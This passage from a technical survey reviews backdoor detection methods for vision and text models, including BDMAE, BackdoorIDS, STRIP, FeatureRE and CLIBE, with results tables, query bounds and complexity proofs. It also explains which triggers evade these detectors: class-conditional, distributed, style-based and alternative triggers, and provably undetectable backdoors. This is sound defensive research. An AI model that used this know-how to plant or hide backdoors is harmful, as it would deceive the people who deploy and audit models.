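A rough calculation shows why the fourth step is necessary. Suppose the trigger fits inside one patch and the label changes exactly when that patch is masked. The trigger patch gets a label score of about 0.75. A harmless patch gets about 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, because the trigger is usually masked at the same time. With only 25 tries, random variation can easily hide a difference of that size.

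The label score works best for small triggers. A random mask often leaves part of a large trigger in place, so the label doesn't change. The image score is weak on small triggers, since a single pixel hardly affects how similar two images look.

The table gives accuracy before and after the repair, using the larger of two autoencoders. The triggers were small patches and icons.

| Dataset | Clean images, before | After | Triggered images, before | After |
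|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 0.9% | 91.1% |
| German road signs | 98.5% | 98.4% | 1.4% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5% | 83.9% | 9.7% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0% | 72.6% | 0.5% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3% | 69.5% | 0.2% | 73.9% |

Sun and colleagues' claim that the method works without compromising clean images holds for the two datasets with small images, but on 100 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy fell by almost 13 percentage points. Triggers that vary from image to image were also harder to remove. With the smaller autoencoder, they still worked 10.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 21.4% on road signs.

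BDMAE runs the classifier just under 50 times per image and the autoencoder a similar number of times. Both counts are far below the 19,110 pair probes for the same 196 patches, and BDMAE still produces a map of the trigger. It saves runs by removing many patches at once and combining the results.

### Masking an image step by step

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, March 2026) screens inputs to vision encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other models use to classify or describe the image. It masks more and more of a suspect image and tracks how its embedding changes, much as TED++ follows an input from layer to layer.

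The method divides the image into 256 patches and masks them one at a time in random order until three quarters are masked, which gives about 193 versions of the image. For a clean image, the embedding should drift gradually. For a triggered image, the embedding should barely change while the trigger still works, then jump to reflect the ordinary content when too little of the trigger is left.

BackdoorIDS detects the jump by grouping embeddings that lie within a certain distance of each other. This limit is the average distance among the first five embeddings, multiplied by 5 for small encoders or 50 for large ones. Suppose a small encoder's first five embeddings of a triggered image are 0.001 apart on average, so the limit is 0.005. A later jump of 0.3 splits the sequence into two groups, and BackdoorIDS flags the image. If the first five embeddings of a clean image are 0.02 apart on average,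 the limit is 0.1, and a sequence that keeps moving in steps of about 0.02 stays in one group.

Huang, Li and colleagues compared their method with PatchProcessing, which they describe as the encoder version of STRIP. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022), which introduced PatchProcessing, found that randomly dropping patches exposed patch triggers and shuffling patches exposed triggers blended into the image. Each cell of the table gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate.

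| Attack | Encoder | Trigger | PatchProcessing | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | White patch | 84.32% / 22.73% | 95.78% / 17.38% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | White patch | 74.66% / 25.13% | 82.75% / 19.18% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ResNet-50 | Optimised patch | 63.11% / 31.84% | 93.08% / 28.38% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, vision transformer | Optimised patch | 82.97% / 26.78% | 95.84% / 25.76% |
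| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5 | Whole image | 41.00% / 27.54% | 97.00% / 23.78% |

The detection rates are high, but so are the false alarm rates. In the test on the CLIP vision transformer, 5% of the images had a trigger, and about five out of six flagged images had no trigger. Using 64 larger patches instead of 256 lowered the false alarm rate for this encoder from 25.76% to 6.67%, but also lowered the detection rate from 95.84% to 86.4%.

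Some of the misses were also less serious, because the trigger did not work on those images. For the Drupe attack, the trigger worked on 89.51% of the images that BackdoorIDS caught but only 48.98% of those it missed.

### Probes that keep almost nothing

Huang, Li and colleagues also varied the masking ratio at which they stopped. Detection and false alarm rates barely changed for final ratios from 0.5 to 0.9. When they masked the whole image, false alarms rose sharply because the embeddings of clean images also changed a lot near the end of masking.

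Few-component probes work near that end of the range. Keeping two of 196 patches masks 99% of the image, and keeping two of 1,024 pixels masks 99.8%. At these levels, a large change in the output is no longer evidence of a trigger, because the output changes for every image. The probes remain valid because they test whether a target class persists when almost everything else is gone. But the classifier's behaviour on ordinary images is a poor guide to its behaviour on nearly empty ones, so a defender should set the threshold using clean images with just as few components, or fill the gaps with real content.

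The results also suggest that two patches may be too few for some triggers. According to Huang, Li and colleagues, a trigger stops working once the mask covers nearly half of it. The BadEncoder trigger is a 10 × 10 square on a 32 × 32 image, so it fills 25 of their 2 × 2 patches, and two patches would make up only 8% of it. It is safer to start with larger patches, or with groups that together keep about 10% of the image, and use the halving search on any group that produces the target class.

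### Runs, data and location

The table compares the methods for one suspect input. The number for few-component probes covers 196 patches, each tested alone and in every pair.

| Method | Runs per input | Clean data from the task | Locates the trigger | Whole-image triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-component probes | 19,306 | Only to confirm a candidate | Yes | Probably missed |
| STRIP | 10 to 100 | To set the threshold | No | Mixed results |
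| STRIP-ViTA | 20 to 100 | To replace words and set the threshold | No | Not applicable |
| RAP | 2 | To adjust the added word and set the threshold | No | Not applicable |
| BDMAE | Just under 50 | None | Yes | Not designed for them |
| BackdoorIDS | About 193 | None | No | 97% detected in one test |

STRIP can work with 10 blends instead of 100 on some tasks. On road signs, using 10 blends added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6. For film reviews, STRIP-ViTA used 20 copies and took 49 milliseconds per review, compared with 12 for an ordinary prediction. The images used for blending don't have to come from the same task. When Gao, Kim and colleagues blended road signs with CIFAR-10 photos, the method still caught every triggered image, although they needed clean road signs to set the threshold.

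As with activation methods, the defender can screen inputs by disturbing them and run the halving search only on the flagged ones. This search takes about nine runs if the trigger fits inside one of 196 patches. After BackdoorIDS flags an image, the patch whose removal caused the jump would be a good place to start the search.

### Source-specific triggers

STRIP has trouble with class-conditional triggers. Gao, Xu and colleagues planted one that made a classifier label images from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as "horse". It worked on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed in distribution, but they conclude that STRIP is ineffective against this trigger without triggered examples for comparison. STRIP probably fails because blending adds evidence for other classes and weakens the evidence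 for the source class, which the trigger also needs.

Probes on a blank background have the same weakness, but masking methods might do better. BackdoorIDS leaves most of the original picture in place during the early steps, and BDMAE tries to restore it. A class-conditional trigger could therefore stay active until the mask covers it, though neither paper tested this.

### Direct comparisons

STRIP's results on triggers that cover the whole image vary between tests. Gao, Xu and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty picture into entire CIFAR-10 images at 70% transparency, and STRIP separated all the triggered images from the clean ones. But STRIP did much worse than Cognitive Distillation in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, where most triggers covered the whole image. A method that pastes image parts into clean images also beat STRIP in nearly every test. Both methods resemble few-component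 probes more than STRIP does, but they can keep much larger parts of the image than those probes do.

Where the defender measures the effect of a disturbance may matter as much as the disturbance itself. *When the World Lies* (2026) tested STRIP on world models, which predict how an environment will change so that a robot or other agent can choose its actions. With eight blends per input, comparing the chosen actions gave an AUROC of 1.00 for a patch trigger. It did not cleanly separate inputs with an additive trigger, which changes pixel values instead of covering them. Comparing the encoder's outputs for the same kind of blends raised the AUROC for the additive trigger to 1.00. The paper also found that the eight extra runs made the action-based version too slow for real-time control.

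## Which triggers does few-component probing miss, and what limits are proved?

A few-component probe exposes a trigger only if one or two components are enough to raise the target-class score. In the invented example below, the trigger has three parts, i, j and k, and the backdoor activates only when all three are present.

| Components kept | Target-class score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| i, j or k alone | 0.10 |
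| Any two of them | 0.10 |
| i, j and k | 0.97 |

Every single score and every pair score equals the score of the blank input, so each pair effect is 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0. A scan of singles and pairs would look the same on a clean model. Extending the formula to three components does reveal the trigger:

v(i,j,k) − v(i,j) − v(i,k) − v(j,k) + v(i) + v(j) + v(k) − v(none) = 0.97 − 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.87

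But a trigger with four necessary parts would also leave this three-way effect at zero, and the number of sets grows quickly with their size. An image cut into 196 patches has about 1.2 million sets of three, which take two minutes to test at 10,000 probes per second. Sets of four take 1.7 hours, and sets of five take more than two and a half days.

Larger patches can still expose the trigger if one or two of them cover all three parts. A defender who already has a triggered input can also use the halving search, but one without such an input has to guess the content of all three parts at once.

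### Triggers spread thinly over an image

Other triggers have no small set of necessary parts, because every pixel contributes a little. Suppose a faint pattern covers all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 image. The pattern raises the log-odds of the target class, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by 8, with each pixel contributing equally.

| Pixels kept | Target-class score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.101 |
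| 100 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.86 |
| 1,024 | 0.997 |

Keeping two pixels raises the score by about 0.001. Ordinary pixels can easily have a larger effect, so no threshold would separate this pattern from harmless content. Real networks don't simply add up pixels, but the example shows why a defender may need to keep hundreds of pixels.

Keeping only a few pixels can also destroy the trigger. A warp moves parts of the image slightly, but you can't tell from one pixel on a blank background that it has moved. Similarly, a sepia tint is only apparent from many pixels together, because one brown pixel from a tinted photo is identical to a brown pixel from a photo of a horse.

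A trigger whose pattern changes from image to image is also hard to confirm. A pair of patches that produces the target class in one image may have no effect when pasted into clean images, so the defender would dismiss a real trigger as an accident.

### FeatureRE

Trigger inversion can change many pixels at once, but the usual version searches for one mask and one pattern that work on every image. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that no single mask and pattern can describe a filter or a warp, because the change to each pixel depends on the original image. The usual penalty on large masks also steers the search away from triggers that alter the whole image.

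Their method, FeatureRE, searches the network's activations instead. In backdoored networks, they found that triggered images tend to produce similar values in a small group of neurons, whatever else the images contain. FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer into A, which turns an image into activations, and B, which turns activations into class scores. For each suspected target class c, it minimises

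L(c, B((1 − m) · a + m · t))

Here a is the activations of a clean image, m is a mask over the activations, and t is the average of the masked activations for images altered by F, a network that turns one image into another. The search adjusts F and m together. F must change each image only slightly, the masked activations must be nearly the same for all altered images, and the mask can cover only about 5% of the activations. FeatureRE flags the model if the trigger it finds sends more than 80% of inputs to the target class.

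This resembles a few-component probe in which the components are neurons. The mask keeps a few activations from the altered images and takes the rest from a clean image. A trigger that covers every pixel can still be small when measured by the number of activations kept.

The table shows the share of 40 CIFAR-10 networks, half of them backdoored, that each method classified correctly. K-Arm is a faster method related to Neural Cleanse.

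| Trigger | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 98% |
| Image filter | 50% | 93% |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 73% | 93% |
| Pattern that varies between images | 55% | 95% |

For the filter trigger, K-Arm labeled all 40 networks clean, although 20 of them were backdoored. TABOR, which penalizes scattered and oversized patterns, correctly classified 50% to 53% of networks on the last three triggers.

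FeatureRE needs the model's weights and about ten clean images per class. It also depends on the trigger's activations being separate from those for ordinary content. When Wang and colleagues tested an attack designed to weaken this separation, FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%. The attack's success rate was also lower, at 93.67% compared with 99.98% for an ordinary patch attack, and clean accuracy was 87.36% instead of 94.34%.

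*UNICORN* (2023) uses one general formula to extend trigger inversion to several kinds of trigger. The triggers it recovered worked 95.60% of the time on average.

### Style and sentence structure in text

A text trigger can also be a property of the whole passage. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the trigger is a sentence structure. "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The two sentences share most of their words, so a probe that keeps only one or two words removes the structure that distinguishes them.

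The detector CLIBE tests a model by changing its weights rather than by searching for trigger words. For each pair of source and target classes, it slightly changes the weights until the model assigns the target label to a few clean texts from the source class. It then runs the changed model on other texts from the source class. In a backdoored model, these texts also tend to get the target label, because the change activates neurons that normally respond to the trigger.

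The table gives the AUROC of CLIBE and two methods that search for trigger words. The first three rows are averages over eight combinations of dataset and language model. The last three are for triggers that work on one source class, which Zeng and colleagues tested only with BERT on news topics.

| Trigger | CLIBE | PICCOLO | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
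| Writing style | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Sentence structure | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Continuation, one source class | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Style, one source class | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Structure, one source class | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The word searches sometimes succeeded. DBS had an AUROC of 1.00 for the style trigger on one sentiment dataset with RoBERTa, perhaps because certain words recur in that style. For sentence structure, success also depended heavily on which clean texts the search used. Zeng and colleagues calculate that fewer than 5% of random choices of texts would allow a success rate of 80%. A defender who finds a promising word should therefore test it on a second set of texts before drawing a conclusion.

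CLIBE requires the model's weights, and it reports a suspicious pair of classes rather than a trigger the defender can read. Zeng and colleagues ran it on 49 popular Hugging Face models and found one that probably had a backdoor of this kind.

### Triggers that work on one source class

A class-conditional trigger is like the three-part example, except that some of the parts it needs are ordinary content from the source class, which a blank background lacks.

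Real images can supply that content, but a defender who averages over all classes may still miss the trigger. Tang and colleagues limited a road-sign trigger to one source class, and its success rate was 98.0% on that class and 4.7% elsewhere. With equal numbers of images from each of the 42 non-target classes, the average is only about 7%.

This averaging weakens Neural Cleanse because the method looks for a pattern that works on images of every class. Tang and colleagues ran it at its standard threshold on 1,376 road-sign networks with class-conditional triggers. It flagged the real target class in 89 of them (6.5%) and also flagged 3,096 harmless classes.

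Knowing the source class does not always make detection reliable. When Tang and colleagues restricted STRIP to blending road signs with images from that class, it still flagged 54.2% of clean images while detecting 95% of triggered ones. Even then, blending weakens the source-class content, so it is safer to paste a candidate patch where it leaves most of the sign visible.

### Other patterns that activate the same backdoor

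A probe can fail by finding nothing, but it can also find a working pattern that differs from the attacker's. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) made effective triggers from colours and cropped pieces of adversarial images, without knowing the original trigger.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, examined what happens to such patterns when a defender repairs the model. They measured the average change in activations that the planted trigger causes, then searched for faint changes to an image that produce the target class and shift the activations in the same direction. These patterns worked on 92% to 100% of images in CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of planted trigger.

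The alternative patterns often still worked after repairs that disabled the original trigger. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 after two published repair methods, BAN and NAD. Abad and colleagues searched for the patterns again on each repaired network.

| Planted trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
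| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Slight warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended pattern | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Pattern that varies between images | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A defender who measured only the original trigger would conclude that both repairs had worked. Retraining a network to ignore the alternative patterns was also unreliable. For three of the four triggers on CIFAR-10, the patterns used in retraining still worked more than 95% of the time after it.

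However, Abad and colleagues computed a new pattern for each image, so an attacker could not print these triggers on a sticker. An ordinary adversarial attack that ignored the backdoor's direction did about as well on the unrepaired CIFAR-10 networks. The paper reports a clean-network baseline for the planted triggers but not for the search for alternatives, so some of the patterns may exploit weaknesses that any network has. The paper calls alternative triggers an inevitable consequence of backdoor training, but its argument depends on assumptions about how a trigger moves the activations. It explains why alternative triggers are likely but does not prove that every backdoor has them.

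A defender can best test a recovered trigger by measuring how often it works on new clean inputs from other classes. Its resemblance to the planted trigger is weak evidence of whether it is dangerous, and on a suspect model the defender has no known trigger to compare it with. A working pattern is grounds for rejecting the model even if nobody planted it. A defender who wants to repair the model and keep it has to make the pattern harmless and then repeat the search on the repaired model.

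### Functional recovery by random search

Hwang and Seok (2026) define this standard formally in *What Response Marginals Miss*. Let z be a candidate trigger and g(z) its attack success rate. Functional recovery means finding any z for which g(z) is at least a chosen threshold τ, whether or not z is the planted trigger.

The simplest method is to draw L candidates at random, test each on r fresh inputs and return one whose measured success rate is at least τ. Hwang and Seok prove that

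chance of failure ≤ (1 − ρ)^L + 2L · e^(−2rη²)

Here ρ is the chance that a randomly drawn candidate works. Every candidate's true success rate must differ from the threshold by at least a margin η, since otherwise a small test could easily put it on the wrong side. The first term is the chance of never drawing a working candidate, and the second covers misleading test results.

To keep the chance of failure at or below δ, it is enough to use

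L = (1/ρ) · ln(2/δ) and r = ln(4L/δ) / (2η²), both rounded up

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 works, the failure limit is 5% and the margin is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, that margin means working candidates succeed at least 95% of the time and all others at most 55%. Then L = 10,000 × ln 40, or 36,889 candidates, and r = 187 inputs per candidate. The total is about 6.9 million queries, which take less than 12 minutes at 10,000 per second.

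The amount of searching needed depends mostly on ρ. A 4 × 4 square of black and white pixels has 65,536 versions, but an 8 × 8 square has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If only one version of the 8 × 8 square worked, random search would have almost no chance of finding it. Alternative triggers help the defender because each one that works across many inputs increases ρ. Hwang and Seok cite an attack called BELT that lowers ρ by making close variants of the planted trigger less likely to work.

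The formula gives a sufficient number of queries for this method only. A search that uses earlier answers to choose the next query may need far fewer.

### Two families with the same statistics

How many fewer queries are needed depends on more than how often the candidates work. Hwang and Seok show this with two families of possible models, FAST and SLOW. In the version with 24 models per family, there are 24 candidate triggers, and exactly one works on each model. The defender knows all the models and candidates in advance but not which model they are testing. Each query adds one candidate to a fixed image and returns the predicted label.

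Each candidate has the same success rate on corresponding models of the FAST and SLOW families. Each query returns each label for the same number of models in both families, so their tables of label frequencies would be identical. Even so, the best possible search always finishes within 4 queries for FAST but can require 7 for SLOW.

The two families differ in which models return which wrong label. In both, certain queries return label 1 for eight of the 16 hard-case models and label 2 for the other eight. In FAST, each query splits the models differently, like asking for one digit of a four-digit binary number, so four queries reduce the possibilities from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1.

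In SLOW, the splits overlap almost completely. After two queries, six of the 16 models can remain. Each further query may rule out only one, so finding the right model takes up to five more queries, seven in total.

If the defender learns only whether the answer was the target class, the two families become identical. Each failed query rules out one model, so the search can take 23 queries. The gap also grows with the size of the family:

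| Possible models | FAST | SLOW | Target or non-target only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

Hwang and Seok also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to behave like the models in both families at all three sizes, using black-and-white 4 × 4 patches as triggers. All 6,048 responses matched the design, and each model's working trigger succeeded at least 99.97% of the time. The query counts in the table therefore also apply to real networks.

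These networks are unusual, though, because Hwang and Seok trained each one to give a particular label for every candidate, including the ones that don't work. An ordinary backdoored model isn't trained to encode information in its wrong answers, and a real defender has no complete list of possible models. When probing, it is still useful to record every label or score, because a probe that doesn't produce the target class may help narrow the search.

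### Deciding whether a network has a trigger

Hwang and Seok count queries and allow unlimited computation between them. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, instead asks how much computation it takes to decide whether a trigger exists when the defender has the whole network. The networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The defender knows where the patch would go, which values its pixels can take and which class is the suspected target. The question has this form:

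There exists a patch t such that, for all inputs x, f(x with t) = c.

The "there exists" half of the statement requires a search over patches, whose number doubles with each extra black-or-white pixel. The "for all" half makes even one patch hard to check, because a single input that keeps its original label rules the patch out. A test on 1,000 images can find such an input but cannot prove that none exists.

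Wurm proved that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which means that it belongs to that level and is at least as hard as every other problem of the same form there. The hierarchy classifies problems by how many times "there exists" and "for all" alternate. The first level contains NP, where a "there exists" question has an answer that is quick to check once supplied, and co-NP, its "for all" counterpart. The second level includes questions that combine "there exists" with "for all", as the trigger question does.

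The proof turns logical formulas into networks. Take the formula (u or v) and (u or not v), where u is the patch pixel and v is the rest of the image. The network counts the true clauses and outputs the target class if the count is below 1.5. If u = 0, exactly one clause is true whatever v is, so the network always outputs the target class and u = 0 is a trigger. If u = 1, both clauses are true and the network doesn't output the target class. A fast method for finding triggers in every network could therefore also decide, for every formula, whether some choice of patch values makes it false whatever the rest of the image is. Complexity theorists believe no fast method can do this.

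Certifying that a network is robust to small changes in its input is a problem at the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. Wurm concludes that no method can decide the trigger question for all networks with polynomially many calls to a robustness checker, unless the hierarchy collapses to a lower level, which most theorists doubt. If it doesn't collapse, a general method also has to do some search over patches.

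The theorem covers patches with a fixed list of possible pixel values, such as 0 to 255, but gradient-based searches usually allow every value in between. In Wurm's construction, a patch pixel set to one half makes both "u" and "not u" false. On one small formula, this value forces the target class although neither allowed value does, so the search would report a trigger in a clean network. Wurm suggests this may be one reason trigger inversion returns patterns that nobody planted. Whether the problem with continuous values is equally hard remains open.

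The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out good detectors. It shows that, on standard assumptions, every fast method must fail on some networks, but those networks may look like encoded logic puzzles and have little in common with a road-sign classifier trained on poisoned photos. Poisoned training often leaves a strong and simple signal, which is why searches like Neural Cleanse succeed on many real models. Defenders can also settle for less than the theorem's "for all" condition, since a patch that works on 97% of test images fails that condition but is still a serious threat.

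The difficulty also depends on patch size. For one or two pixels in known positions, a defender can list every possible patch. That leaves only the "for all" half of the problem, which probing handles by testing a sample of clean inputs. The two halves combine to make detection hard only as the patch grows, and scans of single components and pairs stop working there too.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a stricter limit. Under a standard cryptographic hardness assumption, ordinary pre-trained image classifiers can contain backdoors that no efficient detector can find, even with full access to the weights.
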